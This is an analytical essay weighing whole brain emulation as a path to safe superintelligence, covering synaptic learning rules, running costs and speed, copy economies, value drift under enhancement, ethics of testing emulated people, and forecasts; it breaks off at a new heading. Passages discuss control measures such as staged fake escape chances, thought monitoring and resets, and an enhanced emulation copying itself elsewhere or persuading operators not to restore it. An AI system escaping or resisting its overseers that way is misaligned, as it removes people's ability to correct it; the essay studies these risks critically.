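Most brain models keep the long-term strength of each synapse fixed. They include the electrical state of the cells and sometimes the short-term weakening of synapses with use, but both effects fade. A Tsodyks–Markram synapse with a recovery time constant of half a second keeps about two billionths of the trace of a burst of activity after ten seconds. Neurons that keep one another firing could hold a thought for longer, but the next thought would replace it without any permanent change to the model.

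An emulation of this kind might remember its childhood, because the scan would have captured the synapses that held those memories, but it could not remember the start of a long conversation. According to the memo, its behaviour would probably remain plausible for seconds or minutes. This might be enough to rerun a short moral dilemma, but not for sustained safety research. Zanichelli and colleagues' definition of a "minimal brain emulation" includes full plasticity, with synapses growing and disappearing, so neither of the models behind their own computing estimates would qualify.

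Storing a memory seems to require different things from forming one. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) cites experiments in which drugs that block protein production disrupted a memory if the animal received them during training or shortly afterwards, but had no effect on recall if given six or more days later. A scan might therefore capture old memories but miss the machinery that makes new ones.

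In a survey of 312 neuroscientists reported in the same paper, about 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of connections and synaptic strengths rather than finer molecular detail. But the median respondent gave only about a 40% chance that the structure of an ideally preserved brain would be enough for an emulation. Answers to a related question, about reading memories from such a brain, clustered around 10% and 75%, so respondents disagreed more than the median suggests. "Structure" here included the molecules that preservation keeps in place, so respondents would presumably have given a bare wiring diagram a lower chance. Only about 8% of the people the survey reached took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

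Synapses also appear and disappear. *The Stability of Glutamatergic Synapses Is Independent of Activity Level* describes imaging the same living synapses twice, 24 hours apart. Those that disappeared had been smaller than those that stayed, and new ones were small too. *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a review, mentions a proposal that large synapses hold old memories, while strengthening begins most readily at small ones. If so, deleting small synapses to save computer memory would preserve what a person knows but damage their ability to learn, even though those synapses are more likely to disappear anyway.

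### What it would cost to find the rules

To learn how a synapse changes, researchers have to know its state before and after. The methods that show synapses in full molecular detail kill the tissue, so they capture only a single moment. Light microscopes can follow a few glowing synapses in living cells, as in the 24-hour experiment, but they show little more than changes in brightness. Existing equations reproduce the changes seen under particular laboratory stimulation, but nobody knows whether they hold for normal brain activity.

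The memo suggests getting round this with very large numbers of similar neurons:

1. Grow human neurons of a known type from stem cells, which takes one to three months.
2. Stimulate them in a set pattern, with chosen neuromodulators present.
3. Wait for a set time, then fix the cells chemically.
4. Stain them and read their molecular state under a microscope.
5. Repeat with other neurons, changing the type, the stimulation, the chemicals or the waiting time.

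Each measurement costs an estimated $30 to $100. A million measurements would need about 60 microscopes and cost roughly $100 million. A hundred million would need 6,000 microscopes and cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the $4 billion that the memo allows for scanning the brain with improved light microscopes.

Any estimate of how many measurements are required is close to a guess. About a hundred recordings were enough to work out how the timing of spikes changes one type of synapse, and researchers have fitted detailed models of single chemical pathways with 1,000 to 10,000 measurements. But nobody has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron, and the human brain has between 100 and 1,000 types.

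Suppose there are 1,000 types, and the rule for each depends on ten conditions that are either present or absent, such as a particular hormone. That makes 1,024 combinations per type, or about a million altogether. The $100 million programme would measure each combination once. The larger programme would measure each about a hundred times, which is roughly what the spike-timing work needed. The smaller programme is enough only if most of the conditions act separately, so that researchers don't have to test every combination.

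Neurons in a dish also lack a body, a history and normal sleep, so rules learned from them might not carry over to a living brain. Simulating the molecules in a synapse avoids using a dish, but the memo's estimate is $20,000 to $2 million for each simulated measurement with current methods. Better algorithms could greatly reduce this cost, and AI may be good at finding them.

Most of the rules should apply to everyone, so a project would not have to find them again for each person it copied. The exceptions are rules that vary with a person's genes. A project could read a volunteer's genome cheaply, but it would still have to know how each genetic variant changes the rules.

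### Chemistry and character

The inheritance argument assumes that a copy matches the brain down to whatever level of detail a person's values depend on. Several kinds of evidence suggest that this level includes chemistry, which can affect emotion, memory and thinking without first changing the connectome. The memo lists antidepressants that alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines (a class of sedative) that impair memory formation, and lost sleep, which badly disrupts memory storage. A change to one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that helps break down dopamine, measurably affects how people think. Hormones and stress also change learning.

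The memo concludes from this that the rules for learning are delicate while the fast electrical behaviour of neurons is robust. But the sedative in its examples changes how neurons respond to one another within the hour, which is evidence that errors in fast signalling can also alter a person. The broader conclusion, that slightly wrong chemistry could give a coherent copy a different temperament, still seems right.

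The size of the difference is less clear. Most people who take an antidepressant still love the same people and keep the same promises, and single gene variants usually have small effects. But an emulation might contain thousands of small errors at once, and some would accumulate. If a faulty rule strengthened one class of synapse by an extra 0.1% each day and nothing corrected it, those synapses would be 44% too strong after a year. Real brains have processes that limit such drift, and an emulation would need to reproduce those accurately too.

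Testing might not reveal the problem. Marder and her colleagues simulated a network of five neurons and found three quite different changes that each switched the central neuron from one rhythm to another. Two models of a person could likewise behave the same on an ordinary day for different internal reasons, but respond differently to fear or exhaustion. Behaviour under that kind of pressure would matter most to the people running a safety project.

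### How people stay themselves

Surgeons sometimes cool a patient so deeply that they can stop the circulation, and the brain's electrical activity stops for a time. *Structural brain preservation* reports that this has no major impact on long-term memory or personality, and that people who survive freezing in avalanches do not necessarily lose either. Memory and personality therefore don't depend on continuous electrical activity, which is reassuring for anyone who plans to scan a brain after its activity has stopped.

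People usually remain recognisable to their friends through puberty, pregnancy, illness and old age. Patients who lose a large amount of brain tissue can often still think and speak. Even in healthy brains, synapses change size spontaneously, according to the review of synaptic changes. If character depended on the exact strength of every synapse, nobody would keep the same character for long. An emulation should therefore tolerate a lot of random error in its map.

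Errors in the rules are different because they are systematic. One wrong rule would apply to every neuron of that type throughout the emulated brain, so the errors would push in the same direction instead of averaging out. After a surgeon removes tissue, the remaining neurons still follow the right rules and can adapt to the loss, and a patient who has been cooled for surgery still has every molecule that governs learning after warming up. A closer comparison than either is a drug or a hormone disorder, which can sometimes change a person's character. Being able to think and speak is also a low standard, since someone can do both after their judgement or sympathy has changed.

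Unlike doctors, an emulation's operators could adjust any chemical setting precisely, watch the result and undo it. If the copy seemed more anxious than the original person, they could reduce the anxiety. But without a living original for comparison, they would soon be choosing the copy's temperament themselves.

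## From one emulated person to superintelligence

A faithful emulation of one person, with working plasticity and the right chemistry, would be no cleverer than that person if it ran at ordinary human speed. Its owners could run it faster, run many copies of it or improve its design. In Bostrom's terms, enough extra speed would make it weakly superintelligent, and a better design could make it strongly superintelligent. Copying would do neither, because his definition excludes groups. A company or the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but neither is a single intellect, and nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By that test, a thousand copies of one engineer would count as an engineering firm whose members work together unusually well, though it could still be powerful enough to be dangerous.

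### How fast could an emulation run?

Moravec imagined uploads thinking a thousand times faster than people, and Salamon and Shulman used the same figure. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, forecasts an economy run by emulations, or "ems", and expects about 1,000 times human speed to be typical. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* expects at most about five times on present hardware, for these reasons:

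1. The model moves forward in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. To run at N times human speed, the computer must finish each step in 100/N microseconds.
2. All the chips have to finish a step and exchange their results before any of them starts the next.
3. If 20,000 H100s share the brain, each handles 4.3 million neurons. At 345 operations per neuron per step and 1.3 × 10^14 operations per second, the arithmetic takes about 11 microseconds.
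4. At five times human speed a step may last 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for delivering spikes. At ten times it may last only 10, which is too short even for the arithmetic.

Adding chips would reduce the time spent on arithmetic but raise the cost, and messages between chips would take as long as before. At 100 times human speed, a whole step would last one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network and return.

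Even five times human speed may be optimistic, because the calculation leaves out the time it takes to read the neurons' state from memory. In the Hodgkin–Huxley model, each compartment has four quantities that change at every step: the voltage and the state of three kinds of gate in the membrane's channels. At two bytes each, a chip with 4.3 million five-compartment neurons has to read about 170 megabytes per step, which takes an H100 about 57 microseconds. That alone would keep the emulation below twice human speed. Programmers might reduce this delay by calculating several steps for one neuron before moving on to the next, since spikes take time to travel along axons and don't affect the receiving neurons immediately.

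Hanson assumed hardware built specially for emulation, so the performance of present chips doesn't show that he was wrong. At 1,000 times human speed, each step would last a tenth of a microsecond, and light travels 30 metres in that time. If chips spread through a data centre had to exchange results at every step, they could not stay synchronised at that rate. A much more compact machine might, but nobody has designed one.

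The difference matters for a safety project. A project with a four-year lead over its rivals would get 20 years of thinking time at five times human speed, compared with 4,000 years at the older figure. Its researchers would also have to wait for experiments, which would run no faster than before. Twenty years is still a long time to work on a problem, but someone who thinks five times as fast is hardly superintelligent, even in the weak sense.

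### What a copy would cost to run

At $2 an hour for each chip, 20,000 H100s cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The 2026 memo projects that by the end of 2026 the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s. All of them together could run 2,000 copies at once, and 1% of the chips could run 20. If nobody deleted the weaker synapses, each copy would need 40,000 chips and both numbers would halve.

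Slowing the copies down would not make room for many more. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains Hanson's reasoning that an em running twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing power but the same memory. Slowing an em down therefore saves money only until memory becomes the main cost. Hanson expected cost to stay proportional to speed down to a millionth of human speed, but in the memo's estimate, memory already determines how many chips a copy needs at human speed. Running the copy more slowly would save almost nothing, and running it up to five times faster, if the software allows it, would cost little more.

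An hour of an emulated person's thinking would therefore cost $8,000 at best and $40,000 at human speed. A senior expert charges about $200, so the emulation costs 40 to 200 times as much as hiring the same person. An AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulated person would need several hours, which makes the emulation roughly a million times as expensive. A model that reasons at length costs more, because it generates far more text than it outputs. If it generated a hundred times as much, the emulation would still be about ten thousand times as expensive. The chips for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a large AI model, or about 200 if future models need 100 chips each.

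At these prices, nobody would employ emulations for ordinary work, but a government could afford a few for work that it didn't trust an AI to do. Ten copies running at five times human speed would do about the work of fifty people for $3.5 billion a year, while fifty senior experts would cost about $20 million. The emulations would be worth the difference only if the project needed many copies of one particular person, or needed to test and restart its staff in ways that are impossible with living employees.

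### A cheaper model of the same person

Emulations would cost far less if engineers could distil them by training a smaller neural network to imitate each one. Carlsmith estimates that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain's abilities, so distillation might reduce the computation to about that level, though it may not be possible to compress a particular person that much. A copy that needed only 10^15 FLOP/s would run on about 15 H100s and cost $30 an hour, which is less than the expert charges. The chips available at the end of 2026 could run more than 2.5 million such copies.

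However, 15 H100s have only 1.2 terabytes of memory, or one bit for every 18 synapses in the brain. The smaller network would have to preserve what matters about the person while discarding nearly all the detail of their wiring. This may be possible because brains contain a lot of redundancy, but nobody knows how much of the person would survive.

The training might also be expensive. Engineers will have a lot of data if they can train the network on the spikes of each brain region separately, but far less if they can use only what the emulation says and does. The memo's guess is that imitating the next few seconds of someone's behaviour would be fairly cheap, but the cost of imitating how their beliefs and memories change over months or years is much less certain. The full emulation might have to live through those years to supply examples. At five times human speed, each year would take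 73 days and cost about $70 million.

A network trained only on someone's words and actions would be a simulation of them, and the inheritance argument would not cover it. It would have the same weakness as the language model trained on a diary, even with much more data. Training on the internal activity of each brain region would preserve more of the causes of the person's behaviour. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes using tests of function to decide such trade-offs. Tests can show whether the smaller model still remembers a friend's name or keeps a promise, but the testers have to think of the situations in which it might fail.

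Even a good distilled copy would probably cost more than AI designed for the same job, because it would inherit the brain's inefficiencies. These include the learning methods that chemistry happened to allow and a lot of machinery unrelated to abstract thought.

### An economy of copies

Hanson assumed that copies would be cheap to make and run, and that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. AI has already passed that halfway point. His forecast is still useful for thinking about how competition might change a population of copied people.

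In Hanson's scenario, wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware once employers can choose among 1,000 scanned people and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Most wages go to copies of the 1,000 most productive originals. Ems work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience. "Spurs" do most of the work. These are copies made at the start of a working day that end or retire by its close. They cut costs by a factor of two or three, but nobody learns from what they do. Factories can produce workers as fast as any other equipment, so the economy doubles every few weeks.

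The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), objects that Hanson predicts how ems will behave from how people in general behave, even though employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan expects them to pick the most "robot-like" humans, workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. This is a good objection, and it also matters for safety, because employers could change the values of the em population a lot by copying some people more than others, without anyone altering a mind.

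Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that such selection would favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He calls these groups superorganisms and gives them several advantages:

- Operators can save an emulation at its most alert and productive. For each short task they start a fresh copy from that moment and delete it afterwards, which might multiply output severalfold.
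- They can try different kinds of teaching on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best student as the template for the next generation and delete the others.
- Copies that agree to deletion before experience changes them all keep the same motives, so they can trust one another without contracts or police.

Emulations that insisted on staying alive would compete badly against such a group. If the group starts as one copy in a thousand and doubles every month relative to everyone else, it makes up half the population after ten months.

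Some people might accept these terms. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone with that view might think that deleting today's copy is no worse than forgetting a drunken evening, as long as last night's copy carries on. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

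The full argument needs cheap copies, but operators could be tempted to reset emulated people even if copies were expensive. For an emulation that costs $40,000 an hour and runs at five times human speed, eight hours of sleep would take 1.6 hours and cost $64,000. The operator could save that money by skipping the sleep and restoring a copy saved that morning, when the person had just woken up rested.

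Shulman worries most about what superorganisms could do to everyone else. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal person and replace them before they had time to change their minds. It might have enough copies to assign one to watch each resident. The copies could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny equally well. Superorganisms might also be more willing to start wars. If a surprise attack would destroy the enemy but kill 90% of the attacker's own population, ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, whereas a superorganism could replace the lost copies from the same files. This example is somewhat oversimplified, because the attacker would also lose its computers and be exposed to any third power, but it shows why leaders who are used to deleting copies might take greater risks.

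Shulman also finds some hope in the same stable loyalties, because two distrustful countries could use them to enforce a treaty. Their inspection teams would contain copies loyal to each side. The inspectors would run inside a tamper-resistant program that anyone can check, and could send out only short, public messages. Regularly restoring them to a saved state would make them forget any military secrets they had seen, so each country could let them look everywhere. Such treaties might restrain the competition that pushes people into risky changes to emulated minds. The scheme depends on both countries trusting the computers and knowing exactly which minds they let in. It also has to start before competition changes what the emulations want, which is why Shulman recommends choosing and testing the first ones very carefully.

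### Why improving a mind can change its values

Faster copies and larger teams still think as the original person did. A strongly superintelligent emulation would need a better brain, and engineers could copy a brain without knowing how to improve it. Hanson expects only a limited set of useful adjustments, because brains are complicated. Shulman imagines engineers using trial and error, mimicking the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes in many copies. He expects most of these changes to leave the emulations impaired or mentally ill and a few to make them more capable. Engineers could also add neurons without fitting them inside a skull.

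No part of the brain contains only a person's values, so engineers can't protect those values by leaving one part unchanged. The circuits for reward, fear and attention affect both how well people think and what they care about. For example, a change that helped someone concentrate for longer might work by making them less interested in other people. According to the memo, small chemical changes already alter personality, and making a person much smarter is a far larger intervention.

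TsviBT's *overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* considers distorted values a much greater danger with emulation than with other ways of making people smarter. Structures beneath the cortex are heavily involved in values, and they are harder to model than the cortex because they are more varied. Mathematical ability is also much easier to measure than kindness, so a team might keep a change that made the emulation better at mathematics but slightly less kind.

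Small risks add up over many changes. If each change has a 1% chance of damaging the person's values without anyone noticing, the chance that the values survive 100 changes undamaged is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To raise that to 90%, the risk per change would have to be about 0.1%, and no one knows how to measure a risk that small.

Some changes in values might be improvements. A person who understands more may have good reasons to give up old beliefs, and a project that prevented this would preserve the person's mistakes. But the project would need a way to tell moral progress from damage, and people don't agree on one.

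### Earlier versions as judges

The usual answer is to enhance the person in small steps, saving their state before each step and testing them afterwards, so that engineers can undo a change. Unmodified copies could help to judge the results. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests preserving whole human minds as emulations and asking them what they think about future choices, and a project could ask such a mind about its own enhanced successor. An earlier copy would be unusually well informed, because it would share the successor's memories up to the moment they separated and would probably recognise the excuses the successor tends to make.

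Choosing which version should judge involves a trade-off. If each version judges only the next, the difference in ability stays small, but slight changes can add up until the latest version has little in common with the first. Having the original judge every version keeps the standard fixed, but the original soon can't follow the reasoning of the versions it judges. Engineers could reset the judge to a saved state before each case so that a clever candidate couldn't gradually win it over, though the judge would then learn nothing from earlier cases.

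*Alignment as uploading with more steps* considers a related arrangement, in which an emulation works for the person it came from. It suggests that emulations of some people, but not all, would be attached enough to their originals to serve them in nearly all circumstances, although torture could turn almost any emulation against its original. Over time the emulation would drift away from the original's way of thinking and would have to keep studying her to understand her goals. If scanning destroyed her brain, an unmodified copy would have to take her place.

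None of these safeguards addresses the power an enhanced emulation could gain. Engineers can restore an earlier version only while they control the computers, and the emulation might copy itself elsewhere or persuade them not to restore it. Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading* that even the best people don't put everyone else's interests before their own, and should not have superhuman abilities. Dearnaley expects a race in which the upload that improves itself fastest ends up ruling both the other uploads and biological people, and proposes preventing this with a legal system run by a well-aligned AI at least twice as smart as the smartest upload. If such an AI is necessary, emulation can't be the route to safe superintelligence, because society would need a safe superintelligence first.

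This argument applies best to an open race. A single project could slowly enhance several different people and let outsiders control the computers. This would avoid much of the race, but everyone would have to trust those outsiders.

Enhanced people might also be very lonely. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would wait nearly three hours for a friend who paused for ten seconds. Even at five times human speed, conversation would be tedious, and someone much cleverer than everybody they knew might stop listening to other people. Engineers could provide some company by running the unmodified judges at the same speed and enhancing several people together. But each companion would cost another $350 million a year, and a small group of enhanced people could lose touch with everyone else as easily as one person could.

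### Doing this to a person

If an emulation is a person, its operators would be testing, confining and resetting a person. Bradley and Saad (2025) explore this in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* through an invented emulation named Emma. A company builds her from the averaged scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mind barely works for the equivalent of several million years, and she then spends about another million in states like dreaming or psychosis before she can think clearly. Testers then stage fake escapes and fake chances to exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and try again. For office work, they restore her to a moment when she believes she has just napped after a nice holiday.

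Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company probably wrongs her. Many correspond to safeguards that a careful project would want to use.

| Safeguard | How it may wrong the emulated person |
|---|---|
| Staging chances to seize power | Deceives them |
| Monitoring their thoughts | Invades their privacy |
| Keeping them off outside networks | Imprisons them |
| Limiting their abilities at each step | Stunts them |
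| Removing values that worry the testers | Brainwashes them |
| Deleting a version and restoring an earlier one | May kill someone |

Storing every version would avoid some deletions. But Bradley and Saad point out that it would also mean creating more people, and the company would still need a plan for what eventually happens to them.

A faithful copy of one volunteer would avoid some of Emma's suffering, because it would start out sane and need much less training. The volunteer could also consent before the scan, whereas the company shaped Emma's mind before she was able to answer. People can even agree in advance to being deceived, as participants in some psychology experiments do. But consent becomes harder to rely on as the enhancements continue, because after many changes the person facing the next test is no longer quite the person who agreed to it. A project that wanted real consent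 would have to let that person refuse, but letting a possibly dangerous mind refuse tests would defeat the purpose of testing it.

The problem remains even if one doubts that software can feel anything. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests. They think it unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that her interests are comparable to a human's. In their story, groups of her copies go through about 10 billion subjective years of testing before general release. Weighted by a 1% chance, that is equivalent to 100 million years of testing on people.

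The company might reply that rivals would treat emulations worse, or that humanity's safety comes first. Bradley and Saad answer that people have often justified atrocities by the benefits to their own group, and that companies that act on fear of their rivals help to create the race they fear. This answer is convincing against a company that wants cheap labour. It is less decisive against a project that was the best chance of preventing a catastrophe, though the project would need very good evidence of that.

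Bad treatment could also make an emulation less safe. An emulated person with ordinary human feelings would resent being a slave, and might have good reasons to resist. Dearnaley therefore wants uploads to have human rights, with each original person's single vote shared among all their copies, so that nobody can gain votes by copying themselves.

A project might try to reduce the moral harm by choosing volunteers who sincerely don't mind being deleted. Their attitude might make it less wrong to reset them, but it would not justify making them suffer or imprisoning them. Choosing them would also fill the project with the kind of people Shulman expects to form superorganisms.

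## Cost, timing and whether to pursue it

Emulation can be a route to safe superintelligence only if it arrives before other kinds of AI reach superintelligence, which now looks unlikely. Most forecasts put a human emulation around the middle of the century or later, while AI systems already do expert work in mathematics and programming. Anyone who still wants to pursue emulation needs a reason to think it would be useful even if it came second, and needs to show that the research wouldn't speed up more dangerous kinds of AI.

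### The forecasts

In 1997 Bostrom estimated when computers would be fast enough by counting how many times their speed still had to double. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, so reaching 10^14 would take about six doublings. At 12 to 18 months per doubling, he expected this between 2004 and 2008. He also guessed, much more roughly, that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012. His goal was a machine that learned as a brain does, whether or not it copied a particular person's brain.

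Bostrom also thought that backpropagation, the usual method for training artificial neural networks, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Engineers have since used it to train the largest AI models, so AI could advance without the neuroscience he was waiting for.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, treated the uncertainty more systematically. His program generated 100,000 possible futures, choosing the unknown quantities at random each time:

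1. It picked the level of detail an emulation needs, usually close to the electrical currents within each cell, and looked up the computing power for that level.
2. It picked a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future trend in the price of computing, to find the year when that budget would buy enough.
3. It picked a year within the next 30 for serious work on scanning to begin, and added about ten years, give or take ten, for the work to succeed.
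4. It added a separate and much more uncertain period for learning to turn a scan into a running model.
5. It took the latest of the three dates, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience, as the arrival of emulation.

In a fifth of the futures, computers never became good enough for emulation. Among the rest, emulation arrived by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three quarters. The overall chance of emulation by 2064 was therefore about 40%, assuming the neuroscience problem can be solved. With an older set of computing prices, computers never became good enough in half of the futures, and the overall chance of emulation by 2059 was about 25%.

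*Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a post on Hanson's blog about an earlier version of the model, mainly criticizes Sandberg for making the price of computing level off by about 2040. If prices kept falling, fewer of the model's futures would fail for lack of hardware. Sandberg acknowledged that the results mostly combine his own guesses. The model is more useful for showing how the obstacles interact than for predicting dates.

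Schons based his forecast on dozens of conversations with experts and on trends in the technology. Each stage depends on the success of the one before.

| Brain | Cost | Date | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval fish | About $100 million | In three to eight years | No range given |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | Ten times the cost, ten years later |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

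The human figure looks low beside Schons's own estimate of $100 billion for a first human wiring map, so it seems to depend on equipment becoming much cheaper. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals rather than copy any one person. Emulating a generic human brain would be a great scientific achievement, but a safety project could not choose such a brain for its character, because it would have no life history to examine.

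Other forecasts are roughly consistent with these dates. Eth and colleagues judged in a 2013 paper, which 80,000 Hours cites, that emulation would most likely exist by 2063. The US National Institutes of Health started a programme in 2023 to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

If AI of general human ability arrived in 2036, the late end of the 2026 memo's range of five to ten years, and Schons's human emulation arrived in 2048, emulation would come 12 years after AI. Emulation could still come first if AI progress stalled, or if governments or companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, as they now do on AI. The memo considers funding on that scale unlikely.

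### If human-level AI comes first

An AI as capable as a human scientist could greatly speed up emulation. It could trace neurons through the images, choose experiments and write the simulation software. But according to the memo, even if such an AI existed tomorrow, people or robots would still have to do a good deal of slow physical work:

- To learn how synapses change, a laboratory would have to wait one to three months for each batch of neurons to mature, unless simulations could replace the experiments.
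- To find out whether the scan recorded the right things, the project would have to scan a mouse and run the resulting model. One round of this might take two months, and the project would probably need several.
- To scan the human brain, technicians would have to fix, stain and expand the tissue, which takes several weeks however many people help, and then image it.

The memo puts the total time at about six months if everything works the first time and the project has some $10 billion to spend on equipment. It gives more than a year as a more realistic figure, and a careful project might also include tests of the method on monkeys.

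A six-month schedule seems hardly achievable. Scanning a human brain in one year would require about 16,000 fast light microscopes of a kind nobody has yet built, and 1,000 to 2,000 people to process 1.2 million small blocks of tissue. Finishing in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes. The world makes a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so somebody would first have to build factories to produce them.

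Even a year leaves little time to check the result. Testing whether a copy stayed sane and kept its values through a year of experience would take ten weeks at five times human speed. If the copy drifted, the project would have to correct the learning rules and start the test again.

The memo argues that even a superintelligent AI probably wouldn't find a faster way to scan a brain, because any method has to collect petabytes of information from features about 15 nanometres across, spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue. No known physical method appears able to get that much data out of a living brain without damaging it. This is a good argument against a simple improvement on MRI, but a weaker one against methods nobody has thought of, and by the memo's own account the search for such methods was not very thorough.

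Even a delay of a year or so could matter, because the AI would keep improving in the meantime. By the time the first emulated researcher was ready to help make human-level AI safe, that AI could be far more capable than the researcher.

### Which obstacle falls last

The order in which hardware, scanning and neuroscience become ready would affect how suddenly emulation changes the world. In Sandberg's model, hardware came last in 56% of the futures where emulation succeeded, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

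If computing hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first human emulation will be slow or extremely expensive, and there will probably be only one. Researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, so governments will have had years of warning. If neuroscience is the last requirement, a breakthrough could follow a long period of little apparent progress, when few people were watching the field.

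If scanning comes last, the software and plenty of cheap computers will already exist when the first good scan is made. Whoever has the scan can then run many copies at once, so a few people could become the templates for a large population. Sandberg compares this kind of surplus to a scenario that he and Shulman described in 2010. It could help a careful safety project, because a whole research institute of trusted people could start work almost immediately. But there would also be very little time to discover a fault in the first copy before thousands of others had it too.

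Sandberg measured the surplus by how many emulations a million dollars would run on the day emulation arrived. When scanning or neuroscience was the last requirement to be met, the number was often below a thousand, but in the more extreme cases it reached several billion. Those cases are not credible, because at the top of his range for 2100, one dollar buys more computing than 200 kilograms of matter could do under a physical limit he cites.

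A more modest surplus is quite possible. One emulation would cost $350 million a year today. If that cost halved every two years, it would be about $170,000 a year by 2048, less than a senior expert earns in a year at $200 an hour. If it halved every four years, it would still be nearly $8 million, and hardly anyone would run emulations in large numbers. The price of memory will probably matter most.

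Evidence since 2014 makes it less likely that computing hardware will be the last technology needed for brain emulation to arrive. Sandberg usually assumed models that need around 10^22 operations per second, but the 2025 estimate for a simpler, still fairly detailed model is about 10^19. He also put no limit on the scanning budget, although imaging a human brain with existing electron microscopes would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

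This weakens one argument for emulation. 80,000 Hours suggests that emulation would be more predictable than other AI, since researchers will very likely emulate a worm long before a person. A worm emulation would give the most reliable early warning if computing hardware were the last requirement to be met. The worm may also be a poor guide to progress because it is hard to study. Schons reports that the best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons when it is held still, and less than a third when it can crawl, because its head swings too fast to follow. Researchers could conceivably have a good model of a fish or mouse before they have one of a worm.

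### Would partial success make AI more dangerous?

Research towards emulation could do harm even if nobody ever completes an emulation. Bostrom worried that it would help engineers build neuromorphic AI, which he considered less safe than either emulation or AI designed from scratch. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, describes the relationship between safety and similarity to the brain as a J-shaped curve. As an AI becomes more like a brain, it first becomes less safe, because brains are messy and this makes it hard to give the AI chosen goals. Safety rises again only when the AI is so close to a particular person's brain that it has that person's compassion.

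Later critics have pointed out that almost all the research takes place in the dip of that curve. A project that got most of the way to emulation would produce accurate models of neurons, learning rules and circuits. AI companies could use these to build more capable machines that would not have a person's values. Before any human brain emulation was complete, laboratories would also have collected years of recordings of brain activity, which engineers could use to train AI to imitate that activity directly. One team could try to do everything in secret, but it would need so many specialists and so much equipment that its results would probably leak.

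This is a serious objection to a project that makes real progress, even if the team copies the brain without understanding it, as Hanson's comparison with porting software suggests it might. The team would have to test its methods on small pieces of brain first, and a method that can copy a whole cortex can also copy a useful part of one.

Bostrom also warned that developing emulation first would put the world through two dangerous transitions instead of one, because AI designed from scratch would probably overtake emulations eventually. Such AI doesn't have to keep the brain's architecture. Eth replied that the first transition would be fairly mild, since a brain is hard to improve quickly and the world already contains billions of minds of human ability, none of which has taken over. He argued that emulations of able and ethical people could then make the second transition much safer, and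 that if a team like that could not build a safe AI, biological humans would be even less likely to manage it.

Eth therefore wanted to speed up emulation, but only by methods that help it more than they help neuromorphic AI. He proposed nanoscale probes, devices small enough to record what happens inside many synapses of a living brain at once. He thought emulation would need them, but that engineers could probably find the brain's general principles without them.

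Suppose AI designed from scratch is due in year 0, neuromorphic AI in year 10 and emulation in year 12. If probes bring neuromorphic AI forward by three years and emulation by six, emulation comes in year 6 and neuromorphic AI in year 7. Emulation then comes before neuromorphic AI, as Eth hoped, because they were only two years apart, but it still comes six years after AI designed from scratch. Eth's argument was reasonable when all three were a long way off, but it is much weaker now that AI with little connection to the brain has such a large lead.

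### The case for mapping the wiring

*Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes 2023) makes a narrower case that doesn't depend on emulation coming first. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, theorizes that the cortex and a few other regions run large, general learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of special-purpose circuits, including those behind hunger and social instincts such as compassion.

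He wants scientists to understand the brain's instincts before its learning algorithms. If they understood the learning algorithms first, engineers could build a powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone. At present, most researchers with a talent for algorithms work on the learning algorithms.

A wiring map should help researchers more with the instincts than with how the cortex learns. A map of the cortex mostly shows what a brain has already learned and reveals little about how it learned, as with the weights of a trained artificial network. In the hypothalamus, the particular connections are a large part of what researchers want to know. Byrnes concludes that better mapping would probably do more for safety than for AI capabilities.

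I find no equally good argument for the rest of the work that emulation requires.

An emulation needs the rules by which synapses change, which Byrnes would like scientists to discover later. Even the wiring may help AI a little, as Jin and colleagues' walking fly suggests. Byrnes's case therefore supports paying for brain maps, especially of the hypothalamus and brainstem, more than it supports a full emulation project.

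He sees one way for maps to help emulation. If complete maps of the human brain already existed when scientists worked out how brains learn, emulation might arrive at nearly the same time as brain-like AI. With very good secrecy and some luck, emulations might exist for a few years without brain-like AI. But he lists reasons why emulation might still take years longer, such as needing information that the maps left out.

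### An estimate of the spillover

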